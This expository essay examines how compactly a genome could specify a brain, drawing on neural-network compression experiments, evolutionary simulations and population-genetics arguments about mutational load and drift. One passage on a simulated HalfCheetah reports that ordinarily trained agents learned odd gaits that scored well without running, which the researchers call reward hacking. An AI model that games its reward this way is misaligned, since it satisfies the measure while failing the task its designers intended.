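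For inheritance, rules that produce a working wiring diagram matter more than rules that reproduce a particular one. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) tests this in a simulation of fly vision. Randomized versions of the wiring that keep the total length and the distribution of connection lengths perform close to the real connectome, but always below it. Randomization with looser constraints can outperform the real wiring, but it creates many long connections. Much of the exact detail therefore seems unnecessary for these visual tasks, though the lower performance of the length-matched versions suggests that the fly's wiring also contains useful structure that connection lengths don't capture.

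### The genome as a generative model

The usual metaphors for the genome describe such rules poorly. Mitchell and Cheney object to "blueprint" because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the finished product, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to a part of the brain. A blueprint also omits the building instructions and doesn't account for the differences between genetically identical animals. "Program" allows for a series of steps, but it suggests explicit instructions to be followed in order, which biologists don't find in DNA.

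Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome works as a generative model instead. They draw an analogy with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs into a small set of numbers, called latent variables, and to expand those numbers back into approximations of the inputs. After training on pictures of horses, it can produce recognizable pictures of horses that aren't copies of any it was trained on. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and development does the expanding.

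Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling through a landscape of branching valleys, which is pulled into shape from below by ropes attached to pegs. Each peg represents a gene. Every valley depends on many pegs, and every peg affects many valleys, so a small mutation usually changes the landscape only slightly. Selection can still change one trait at a time, because a suitable combination of small genetic changes can alter that trait while their effects on other traits cancel out.

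In *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits*, Liu, Li and Chen (2025) trained a variational autoencoder on the wiring of 3,285 circuits from mouse visual cortex, each with 80 to 100 neurons. The network compresses each circuit into 32 numbers. It can also generate new circuits that resemble real ones in statistics such as clustering, and 2,000 samples included no duplicates and no copies from the training data. So 32 numbers are enough to specify a plausible circuit, but only when combined with a decoder whose weights contain a great deal of information about mouse cortex.

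The analogy is limited because an autoencoder is trained by comparing each output with the original and correcting the network, whereas selection acts only through survival and reproduction. Mitchell and Cheney attribute the genome's compression to the costs of adaptation and of connections between genes, but they also list the pressures that drive compression among their open questions. Their proposal describes what a compressed genome would be like but doesn't establish that evolution favours a shorter one.

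The objection to the word "program" also doesn't affect the argument from description length, since a program in Kolmogorov's sense can be as disorganized as DNA. The emphasis on variation matters more, because it fits the view that the genome only has to guide development towards one of a range of acceptable brains.

### Specific knowledge

A short rule can build a very large circuit without giving it any particular function. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules can produce the regular filters of the retina or visual cortex, but can't directly encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of a fox. A rule that treats all neurons of a type alike can't encode information specific to only a few of them.

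Specific knowledge therefore needs extra information, though perhaps not much. Barabási and Barabási note that in the fly, smell neurons with the same receptor all connect to the same set of second-stage neurons. If a rat had a receptor type that responded only to foxes, one more table entry linking it to fear circuits might be enough. Web-building looks harder because each movement has to fit what the spider has already built. A short rule could also specify a circuit that learns, but a spider that builds a web soon after birth has little time to learn how.

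## Experiments that pass trained networks through a small artificial genome

Regular patterns such as grids and repeated modules take few bits to specify, but it isn't obvious that a working skill can be specified so briefly. Shuvaev and colleagues studied this in artificial neural networks, where they could measure both the size of the genome and the skill of the brain exactly. A small network, the g-network, stands for the genome and generates the weights of a large network, the p-network, which stands for the brain. The p-network then attempts a task "at birth", with no further training.

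### How the algorithm works

The g-network takes the binary labels of two neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers generates all the weights of the p-network.

The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The p-network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, for a total of 636,010 adjustable numbers. Every neuron has a ten-digit label. For a pixel, five digits give the row and five give the column, in a code where neighbouring positions differ by a single digit. The hidden units are numbered from 1 to 800. One g-network generates the weights into the hidden layer, another generates the weights out of it, and a third generates the hidden units' biases, which set how easily each unit becomes active. In the largest version, the genome has 1,973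 numbers.

Training alternates between the two kinds of network:

1. Give the p-network random weights.
2. Train it briefly on the task by gradient descent. For MNIST this means 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
3. Train the g-networks, also by gradient descent, to predict the p-network's new weights from the labels.
4. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-networks' predictions.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 500 rounds.

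Step 4 makes this more than ordinary compression. Each round of training starts from weights that the g-networks can produce, so the search stays close to networks that are both compressible and capable. If the researchers had instead trained a p-network to the end and compressed it once, the g-networks would have had to approximate weights that nothing had pushed towards a regular pattern.

In principle the aim is to minimize

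$$J(G) = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

where $E_0(G)$ is the error at birth of the p-network that genome $G$ generates, $H(G)$ is the entropy of the genome (its information content), and $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting to save a bit. This formula resembles a simplicity prior, since it charges for every bit.

In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues use the number of parameters in place of entropy, choose a genome size and minimize the error at that size. This replaces the penalty per bit with a cap on genome size, so the resemblance disappears. The parameter count is also a rough measure of information. At the usual 32 bits each, 1,973 parameters take about 63,000 bits, but they would take a quarter of that if 8 bits of precision were enough.

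### Ability at birth

The table gives the main results. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. BeamRider is a video game, and HalfCheetah is a simulated animal that has to run as fast as it can.

| Task | Numbers in p-network | Numbers in genome | Compression | Performance at birth | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
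| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 900 | about 3,500-fold | near the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 4.9-fold | near the trained score | – |

Guessing would score 10% on either set of images, so these genomes clearly encode a skill. BeamRider has the highest compression, but it is a weaker test than that suggests because ordinary training only doubled the score of a random network. The genome therefore had a smaller improvement to reproduce.

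As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights that the MNIST genome had generated among the connections, to test whether their arrangement mattered. Performance at birth fell to chance, so the genome had encoded which connection gets which weight. But the shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary random one. Some of the improvement in later learning therefore comes just from having weights in a suitable range, which a genome could specify in very few bits.

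It is easy to read too much into the compression ratios, because they depend on how many redundant weights the p-network has. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that standard pruning can delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss. Suppose the MNIST network had 1,600 hidden units instead of 800. Each hidden unit's label would need one more bit, and the genome would grow from 1,973 numbers to 2,038. If performance held up, the ratio would rise from 322 to 624, even though recognizing the handwritten digits would be no harder.

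The absolute size of the genome is more informative. About 8 kilobytes are enough to specify a network that recognises digits with 94% accuracy, which puts an upper bound on that network's description length, given the decoder. Like the egg cell, the decoder also contributes information. The pixel labels already contain the geometry of the image, and the CIFAR-10 network has a convolutional layout, which applies the same small filters across the image. People designed both, and the genome's size includes neither.

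### Whether compressed networks adapt better

Shuvaev and colleagues also expected compressed networks to adapt better to new tasks, because a genome too small to hold every detail would keep the most useful features. The bottleneck would act as a regularizer, discouraging the network from fitting accidental details of its training data.

The first test failed. It used Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes instead of digits. A p-network that started with the digit-reading genome learned to classify clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspect that reading digits is too simple a task to require general knowledge of images.

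On CIFAR-10, compression didn't speed up learning even on the original task. The compressed networks started at a higher level of performance than a random network, then followed the same learning curve from that later point.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, was more encouraging. When the researchers transferred all nine layers, the compressed version did as well as a direct copy of the trained weights, with about 92 times fewer numbers. When they transferred only the first layer and set the rest randomly, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. The compressed version also did better when they transferred the first two layers. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers are specific to CIFAR-10's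 ten categories.

This result is the paper's best evidence that a small genome retains what is general. But the advantage appeared only when the later layers were discarded. With all nine layers, compression saved space but did not improve performance.

In HalfCheetah, Shuvaev and colleagues report that ordinary training usually led to odd movements, such as tumbling on the head or gliding on the back, while the compressed networks used only conventional gaits. The odd movements earn about as much reward as running, and the researchers call them reward hacking, meaning that the system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed networks took much longer because their odd movements no longer worked.

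The learning curves for this task come from only four training runs. If ordinary training produced a normal gait half the time, four runs would all do so by luck once in 16 times. Odd gaits appeared more than half the time, so luck is a less likely explanation than that, but four runs in one simulated body are weak evidence for a general rule. The compression was also far milder than in the other tasks. Even if the effect is real, it may not be specific to genomes, since other regularizers might also discourage odd gaits.

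### Genomes that leave details to chance

In Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm, a genome always produces the same network. Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, let chance fill in the details, as it does in real development. Their genome is a table of cell types. For each pair of types $i$ and $j$ it stores an average weight $\mu_{ij}$ and a spread $\sigma_{ij}$, and development draws each individual weight at random:

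$$w_{ab} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{ij}, \sigma_{ij}^2)$$

Here $a$ is any neuron of type $i$ and $b$ any neuron of type $j$. Gradient descent adjusts the averages and spreads so that the networks drawn from them perform well.

Lachi and colleagues, two of whom were on the original team, ran both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The original method did better at low compression, while the random one did better at high compression, where its performance declined much less. A random genome could in principle reproduce a fixed one if every spread were zero, but the training objective includes a penalty that becomes infinite at that point.

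The random method was weaker at controlling movement. Even with as many cell types as hidden units, and so no compression, it earned only about 75% of an ordinary agent's reward with a simulated four-legged "ant" and about 45% with a version of HalfCheetah, another simulated body. Performance declined gradually as the number of types fell, and dropped sharply at around 16.

Lachi and colleagues also found that networks drawn at random for the ant did better on average than the single network with every weight set to its average value. They explain this by the curvature of the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

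$$\mathbb{E}[L(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)] - L(\mu) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}[\rho_i^2]$$

The left side is the average loss of the random networks minus the loss of the average network. On the right, $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$, and $\rho_i$ is how far the random draw moves the weights in that direction. Where the curvature is negative, a random step either way tends to lower the loss.

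But the average network is a weak baseline, because training scored only random draws and never tuned the average network itself. The average network also has fewer distinct units than its size suggests. If every connection between two types has the same weight, all the hidden units of a type receive the same input and, with equal biases, compute the same output. A layer of 128 units of 64 types can then compute no more than a layer of 64 units. Random draws make the units differ without lengthening the genome. The result therefore doesn't show that randomness beats a fixed genome trained without it.

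The experiment is more useful as evidence about how much a genome has to specify. Each draw gives a different network, but a typical draw performs well on the image tasks. At least for these tasks, a great many wirings must work, and chance can determine which of them a genome produces.

Among 100 ants drawn from one genome, however, some ran much better than others, and those that did well with normal legs also tended to do well with longer ones (a correlation of 0.64). For a simulated four-legged robot, skill on rough ground was almost unrelated to skill on stairs (a correlation of 0.065). Lachi and colleagues suggest that such variety could help a population survive in an unpredictable environment. They present the model as a proof of concept, not an accurate picture of evolution.

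### A genome that links copies of a module

The experiments so far mostly used networks that pass signals in one direction. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies a g-network to recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back on one another and so retain information about earlier inputs. The network receives a stream of bits. In one task, it must report whether the last $n$ bits contain an odd number of 1s, for every $n$ from 2 up to some limit $N$. In the other, it must compare the latest bit with earlier ones.

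The network grows as the task gets harder. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learns the case $n = 2$. Once it is more than 98% accurate, the training program copies the module, freezes its internal wiring and assigns the copy to $n = 3$, and so on. Hamidi and colleagues found the links from each module to the next either by training them directly or by having a g-network generate them from the indices of the source neuron, target neuron and module.

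Direct training needs $M^2$ weights for each new module of $M$ neurons. With 80 neurons per module and $N = 40$, there are 38 sets of links and 243,200 weights. A g-network of the size they describe has roughly 3,000 numbers, about 80 times fewer. Most of these are in a list with ten numbers for each neuron position and each module, so another module adds ten numbers to the genome instead of 6,400. The genome grows in proportion to $M$, whereas with Shuvaev and colleagues' binary labels it grows only logarithmically.

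The tasks suit this kind of genome very well. To go from the last $n$ bits to the last $n + 1$, a network only has to take one more bit into account, so every module can use nearly the same links. The g-network arrived at such a solution, with links that were strongly correlated between modules (0.67 to 0.90), while directly trained links were almost uncorrelated (0.05 to 0.14). A network trained on a task without this repetition might not compress nearly as well.

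Hamidi and colleagues also report that the generated networks are more robust. They added random noise to the links after the networks had learned the tasks up to $N = 40$. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the networks with generated links kept more of their accuracy. However, the noise had the same absolute size in both groups, although their weights differed in scale. If the generated weights were larger, the same noise would have disturbed them proportionally less.

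Noise in the links is more like an error in development than like a mutation. A mutation would change a number in the g-network and could alter thousands of links at once, so robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other.

The study shows, independently of the original team, that a small generator can replace a large set of trained weights. Training through a g-network was less reliable than direct training in that some g-networks took a while to begin learning, depending on their random starting values. The study doesn't measure ability at birth. The internal wiring of the modules never passes through the g-network, and gradient descent trains the output connections separately.

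### From gradient descent to natural selection

Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm departs from biology most obviously in step 3, which fits the genome to weights that the p-network acquired by training. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquire during life. Animals have no known way of writing their synaptic strengths into their DNA.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an untrained g-network produced weights from which the nine-layer p-network couldn't learn, so the p-network kept most of its own trained weights in the early rounds. The share it kept after $n$ rounds was $e^{-n/20}$, which is 61% after ten rounds and less than 1% by round 100. Much of what one generation learned in the early rounds therefore reached the next without passing through the genome.

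Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the Lamarckian step is unrealistic but argue that its net effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution. They cite the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn a skill quickly survive better, so selection can gradually make the skill innate. It may then look as though offspring had inherited what their parents learned. This is a reason to think evolution could reach a similar result, but it doesn't show that evolution could find the same genomes.

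Lachi and colleagues avoid the Lamarckian step, because they adjust the genome directly according to how well its networks perform. But they still use gradient descent, whereas mutations arise without any guidance about which change would help. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and selection can only keep or discard them. Natural selection might take vastly longer to find a genome that gradient descent finds in a few hundred rounds, or might never find it. Barabási and Beynon note that attempts to imitate evolution have not yet led to a systematic way of discovering powerful network designs.

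Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, object to the Lamarckian step in earlier work and remove it. In their simulation, each network inherits starting weights, trains, and receives a fitness score for its performance after training. The fittest networks then pass on their starting weights, with random changes, but none of what they learned.

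On CIFAR-10, Shuvaev and colleagues' genomes gave networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. The outcome here was almost the reverse. After 4,000 generations of selection on a task of learning facts such as "a canary can fly", the networks were no better at birth, but they learned the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history.

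The results probably differ because Shuvaev and colleagues minimized the error at birth, whereas Midler and Vazquez counted only performance after training. When Midler and Vazquez selected networks for performance without any training, the networks did evolve innate skill. On a pole-balancing task, these networks kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps, while those selected for performance after training managed about five, no better than untrained ones. Random changes and selection can therefore produce innate ability, at least in small networks with simple tasks.

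This is weak evidence about the bottleneck, though, because the genome in these simulations is the full, uncompressed list of weights. The learning result is also provisional, since reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete. One asked for a comparison without selection, to measure how much selection contributes to the effect, and another suspected that the result depends heavily on how much training each generation receives.

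The closest approach to Darwinian evolution with a small genome is Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*. Their genome mainly encodes rules by which connections change during life. A common rule of this kind is

$$\Delta w = m\,(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the two neurons, $m$ is a signal that turns learning up or down, and $A$ to $D$ are inherited numbers. If every connection has its own four numbers, the genome is larger than the network. Wang and colleagues instead build each of the four from one number belonging to the first neuron and one belonging to the second. Between two layers of 100 neurons, this reduces the inherited numbers from 40,000 to 800.

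To improve the genome, the researchers made many slightly altered copies, let each one control an agent that had to learn its way around random mazes, and moved the genome towards the copies that scored best. They calculated no gradients through the network, and nothing an agent learned entered the genome. In very difficult mazes, a genome of about 1,300 numbers beat a more conventional learning system with over 20,000. So a search guided only by fitness can find a capable small genome. But the changeable connections start at random in every life, so the genome provides a way of learning and very little innate circuitry. The search also blended the results of many scored copies, which is more efficient than natural selection among individuals.

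The experiments show that networks can be both capable and highly compressible, which was far from obvious for skills such as recognizing photographs. They give much weaker evidence that natural selection would find such networks, because none of them combines a small genome, Darwinian inheritance and a test of ability at birth.

These experiments also don't test whether compression favours slow programs, because none of them involved a trade-off between a short, slow circuit and a long, fast one. A compressed MNIST network has the same layers as an uncompressed one, so it classifies a digit just as fast. The extra work of generating 636,000 numbers happens entirely during development.

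The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers chose the genome's size, so the results can't show whether selection would shorten a genome that was free to grow or shrink.

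## What it costs to keep a bit in the genome

Whether selection would shorten a genome that was free to grow or shrink depends on what each extra bit costs. The word "bottleneck" can refer to three different limits, which would push evolution in different directions:

- A cap is a maximum on the information a genome can hold. It forces compression once the genome is full, but until then there is nothing to gain from saving a bit.
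- A price is a loss of fitness for each bit the genome keeps. It rewards every saving, however much room is left, as a simplicity prior does.
- A rate limit is a maximum on the bits that selection can add per generation. It favours designs that are a few changes away from what the species already has, whether or not the whole description is short.

Shuvaev and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a constraint that forces lossy compression, meaning a cap on how much information the genome can hold. The evidence for a hard cap is weak. The argument for a simplicity prior requires something else, that each extra bit reduce fitness. The evidence supports such a penalty, but in species with small populations, such as ours, it is so small that genetic drift usually outweighs it. There is probably also a limit on how fast selection can add information to the genome, though estimates of it differ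 by orders of magnitude.

### DNA itself is cheap

Genomes range from about $10^5$ nucleotides in some bacteria to more than $10^{11}$ in some plants, and their size has little to do with how complex the organism is. Zador cites the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times as long as ours, and infers that the human genome could have been much larger, so its limited capacity might be "a feature rather than a bug".

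Total length is a poor guide to capacity, however, because most of a long genome may do nothing. According to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020), half to two-thirds of human DNA consists of inactivated transposable elements, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. If only a tenth of our DNA is functional, we carry about 2.7 billion nucleotides that evolution could have used but didn't. Even a lungfish-sized genome, about forty times as long as ours, would hold only $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ bits, about 1/15,000 of what Zador's list of connections requires.

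Zador is right that a shortage of DNA didn't keep the functional part of the genome small. But its small size isn't necessarily useful. Functional DNA might just be hard to maintain, or there might not have been much more to store.

The energy needed to keep a bit in the genome is too small to be the main burden. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* estimates that adding one nucleotide takes about 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy currency. Building a bacterium takes about 10 billion, so one more nucleotide lowers its fitness by about one part in $10^8$. In multicellular species, whose cells are much larger, the same calculation gives about one part in $10^{11}$. Even in a fairly large animal population, an insertion would have to be longer than 10,000 nucleotides before selection could act against the energy it uses.

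### The upkeep of a functional site

Functional DNA imposes a further burden, because mutations keep damaging it and selection has to keep removing the damage. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane analysed this burden in 1937.

Take one functional site in a species with a single copy of its genome. In each generation, mutation spoils the site in a fraction $u$ of the working copies. Carriers of a spoiled copy leave a fraction $s$ fewer offspring, so selection removes a fraction $s$ of the spoiled copies. If $q$ is the share of the population with a spoiled copy, the two processes balance when

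$$u = sq, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{u}{s}$$

The average loss of fitness is the share of carriers times the loss each one suffers, $qs = u$, so it doesn't depend on how severe the mutation is. A mutation that leaves its carriers with 0.1% fewer offspring becomes a hundred times as common as one that leaves them with 10% fewer, so both reduce the population's average fitness by the same amount.

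With $L$ sites that affect fitness independently, average fitness relative to an organism with no harmful mutations is

$$(1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

The shortfall is called the mutation load. Each extra site lowers average fitness by a fraction $u$. People have two copies of the genome, so $L$ counts each site twice. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take the human mutation rate to be $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ per nucleotide per generation and assume that 40% of mutations at functional sites are harmful, which makes $u$ about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

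If sites act independently, the burden of maintaining information in the genome rises roughly with the number of bits. A site where only one letter works holds 2 bits, and all three possible changes do harm. If two letters work equally well, the site holds 1 bit and two of the three changes do harm.

When sites interact, the selection needed to maintain a genome can greatly exceed what the information gained through selection would suggest. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give an extreme example from a standard model in which the effect of every site depends on every other. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million sites and stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any single change would then be harmful, so selection must maintain all 5 million sites, even though almost the whole sequence is still random.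 Counting 2 bits per site would wrongly attribute 10 million bits to selection. Sites in real genomes interact less than this, but interactions are still common, so the selection needed to maintain a genome is better understood as depending on how many sites a mutation could harm than on the genome's description length.

### Savings that drift hides

Suppose a mutation lets the genome do the same job with $n$ fewer functional sites. Genomes with this mutation acquire $nu$ fewer harmful mutations per generation, so its advantage is about $nu$.

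In a finite population, chance also affects which variants spread. Biologists call this genetic drift. *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture* gives the usual rule that drift dominates when $2N_e s$ is far below 1, where $s$ is the variant's advantage. $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. Selection can therefore act reliably on the saving only if

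$$nu > \frac{1}{2N_e}, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{1}{2N_e u}$$

For humans, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use an effective population size of about 10,000. The threshold is then

$$n > \frac{1}{2 \times 10^4 \times 5 \times 10^{-9}} = 10{,}000 \text{ sites}$$

A shorter description therefore has to save up to 20,000 bits, or 10,000 sites at two bits each, before selection reliably favours it. Other conventions for the drift limit change this figure by a factor of about two. Ten thousand sites is more than the coding sequence of several typical genes, and few single mutations could make that much DNA unnecessary.

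Smaller savings still slightly affect which changes spread. In a species with two copies of its genome, a change with a small advantage $s$ is about $e^{4N_e s}$ times as likely to spread through the population as a change with an equal disadvantage. In humans, saving one site improves these odds by only 0.02%. Doubling them requires saving about 3,500 sites, or 7,000 bits, whereas under a simplicity prior a single bit is enough. Upkeep therefore biases human evolution towards short descriptions, but about 7,000 times more weakly per bit than a simplicity prior would. This assumes that mutation produces both changes equally often, so any bias in which variants arise would be additional.

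The loss of fitness from keeping a site matters more in microbes. With a population of $10^8$ and a mutation rate of $10^{-10}$, the threshold falls from 10,000 sites to 50. Held, Klemmer and Lässig (2018), in *Survival of the simplest*, argue that in microbes that don't exchange genes, the loss per site may also rise with the size of the genome. In their model, mutations gradually make each gene's protein less stable. Because an asexual organism inherits all its genes together, a good version of one gene can spread along with poor versions of others. Each gene kept therefore makes selection on the rest less effective, and the total loss grows with the square of the number of genes. For a bacterium with 5,000 genes, adding 10% more would reduce fitness by about 3%, compared with 0.05% in a simpler model without this effect.

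Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, removes the effect once the recombination rate exceeds a low threshold. Held and colleagues find that average rates across the tree of life are well above this threshold. In animals with large brains, each site therefore reduces fitness by the ordinary amount, and their populations are so small that selection can barely act on that reduction.

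Even DNA with no function may be a slight disadvantage. *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction* (Luiselli, Banse and colleagues, 2025) models duplications and deletions that can start anywhere in the genome and sometimes disrupt a gene. A longer genome undergoes more of them, so $k$ extra nucleotides carry a disadvantage of about $2k\mu$, where $\mu$ is the rate of each type of mutation per nucleotide. But duplications are more often harmless than deletions, which makes genomes grow. The balance between these effects depends on population size multiplied by mutation rate, and larger populations end up with less noncoding DNA. The model fixes the number and length of the genes in advance, so it can't show whether evolution would make them more compact.

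Comparisons between species haven't settled how much the burden of extra DNA matters. In *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution*, Lynch (2011) defends the hypothesis that genomes grow in small populations because drift overwhelms selection against excess DNA. Whitney and Garland had found no effect of drift after allowing for shared ancestry. Lynch replies that they tested for a steady relationship between drift and genome size, whereas the hypothesis predicts a threshold. *ZW Sex Chromosome Differentiation in Palaeognathous Birds* still describes the question as unresolved.

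### Whether upkeep adds up to a cap

Even if each functional site adds little load, the total could become too great for a species to survive, which would limit the number of functional sites. If 10% of the human genome is functional, the formula implies that a person with no harmful mutations would be about 24 times as fit as the average. The biologist Dan Graur argued in 2017 that a ratio this large is impossible. He interpreted it as the number of children each surviving adult must have to keep the population steady, and used historical data to set the maximum at 1.8. With Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' mutation rate, his criterion would limit the functional share to about 2%.

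Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object that no one has ever been free of harmful mutations or ever will be, and that selection acts on differences between real people. Suppose each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1% when a person has two copies and by 0.5% when they have one. If 10% of the genome is functional, the average person carries about 640 such mutations, give or take 25. Among a billion people, the one with the fewest would have about 125 fewer than average and be only 1.9 times as fit as the average person. If the entire genome were functional, the ratio would be 7.4, or 1.9 again if each mutation were a tenth as harmful. Mutational load therefore doesn't set a firm cap on how much of the genome can be functional. The comparison of 240 mammals also contradicts a limit of 2%, since it found constraint in roughly a tenth of the genome.

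An older argument for a cap comes from the chemist Manfred Eigen, who asked how long the first self-copying molecules could have been. If each letter mutates with probability $u$, a copy of $L$ letters is free of errors with probability $e^{-uL}$. If half of the copies survive to reproduce, selection can keep the sequence intact only while more than half are free of errors:

$$e^{-uL} > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad L < \frac{\ln 2}{u}$$

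This is the error threshold. Beyond it, errors build up faster than selection can remove them, which Eigen called an error catastrophe. A molecule that miscopied one letter in a hundred could be only 69 letters long. With the human value of $u$, the limit is about 140 million sites, less than half of the 332 million found in the mammal comparison. We can exceed the threshold because it applies to exact copies of a whole sequence, and sexual reproduction doesn't depend on any copy being free of errors.

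In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed a cap of 25 MB for humans, which would be a third of the 75 MB that the functional tenth of the genome could hold. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, started from the principle "one mutation, one death": on average, each harmful mutation that enters the population takes one death to remove. Copying errors occur at about $10^{-8}$ per nucleotide per generation. If selection removes about half of the offspring, Yudkowsky reasoned, it can maintain about $10^8$ nucleotides, which hold

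$$10^8 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 25 \text{ MB}$$

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't produce the expected limit. In Wei Dai's version, the amount of information the population could maintain seemed to scale with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

A later summary on the forum LessWrong explains the mistake. One mutation may cause one death, but one death can remove many mutations. If people carry $M$ harmful mutations on average, the number varies between them by about $\sqrt{M}$. Sexual reproduction recreates this variation every generation, so if the worse half fails to breed, the average falls by about $\sqrt{M}$ each time. That can offset $uL$ new mutations as long as

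$$uL \lesssim \sqrt{M}$$

Since $M$ can be at most about $L$, the genome can have up to roughly $1/u^2$ functional sites. With $u = 10^{-8}$, that is $10^{16}$, far more than any genome contains. According to LessWrong, the bound's failure doesn't show that the human genome holds more than 25 MB.

### Long genomes with vague instructions

Watkins had reached the inverse-square result in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), using a thought experiment. Alice is in prison and can send a message to Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce over many generations, then releases them, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information she can send this way measures how much information selection can put into a genome.

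Without sex, Alice can send about $(\log N)/u$ bits, where $N$ is the number of flies. With sex, she can send about $1/u^2$ bits, but only if she uses a very long genome and specifies each site weakly. Bob learns little from any single site, because it often has the wrong letter by chance, but he can recover the message from thousands of sites together, as in an error-correcting code. Watkins doesn't know whether natural selection ever produces such codes. The full capacity also requires a population larger than about $1/(4u)$, which for humans would be at least 20 million.

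Hledík and colleagues extend the result to smaller populations. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds from what mutation and drift alone would produce. A site that selection fixes on one of four letters contributes 2 bits, and a site where selection shifts the odds only slightly contributes a small fraction of a bit. They compare the information a population maintains with the variation in fitness that selection needs to maintain it. When selection on each site is strong, it maintains about $(\ln 2)/u$ bits per unit of this variation, which has the same form as Eigen's threshold. When selection is weak, it can maintain up to about $N/u$, so each bit may need thousands of times less variation in fitness.

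In one simulation, each of 40 individuals had 1,000 sites, with two possible variants at each site. Selection was so weak that the better variant was present only about two times in three, so each site held 0.088 bits. Together the sites held 88 bits, at about a fiftieth of the cost of strong selection.

For humans, the weak-selection formula gives a limit of about $8 \times 10^{11}$ bits per unit of cost, more than a hundred times what the whole genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues conclude that genome size or other factors are probably more limiting, and they leave open how much information a real genome can maintain. Parts of a real genome are under strong selection, and interactions between sites make information harder to maintain.

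These results also complicate the idea that every bit needs the same amount of upkeep. In a sexual species, a bit may need the least upkeep when it is spread thinly over many sites, which makes the genome longer. This doesn't mean that evolution favours such an arrangement, but reducing upkeep can conflict with keeping the genome short.

A real limit on genome size would, in principle, force compression. *Less Can Be More* simulates simple cells that need 25 functional RNA structures. Cells with room for 25 RNA sequences could reach full fitness without adapters, which let a small set of sequences encode more structures, but cells with room for only ten needed them. The compression came from a lack of space, and there is little evidence that the human genome has run out of space.

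### How fast selection can add information

The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that a species gains at most about 1 bit per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has $b$ offspring and two survive to breed, selection can add at most about

$$\log_2 \frac{b}{2} \text{ bits per generation}$$

Four offspring give 1 bit and sixteen give 3. Worden's limit applies to the whole species, and all the species' traits have to share it.

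The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999, using a model in which a genome has $G$ bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. With recombination, individuals differ by about $\sqrt{G}$ good bits, so removing the less fit half raises the average by roughly that much. A genome of $10^8$ bits could gain about 10,000 good bits per generation.

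Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines the information being gained, and that fitness isn't a sum. The parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together. If neurons of type A must connect to type B and not to type C, a single wrong detail can disable the whole circuit. Fitness is therefore more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

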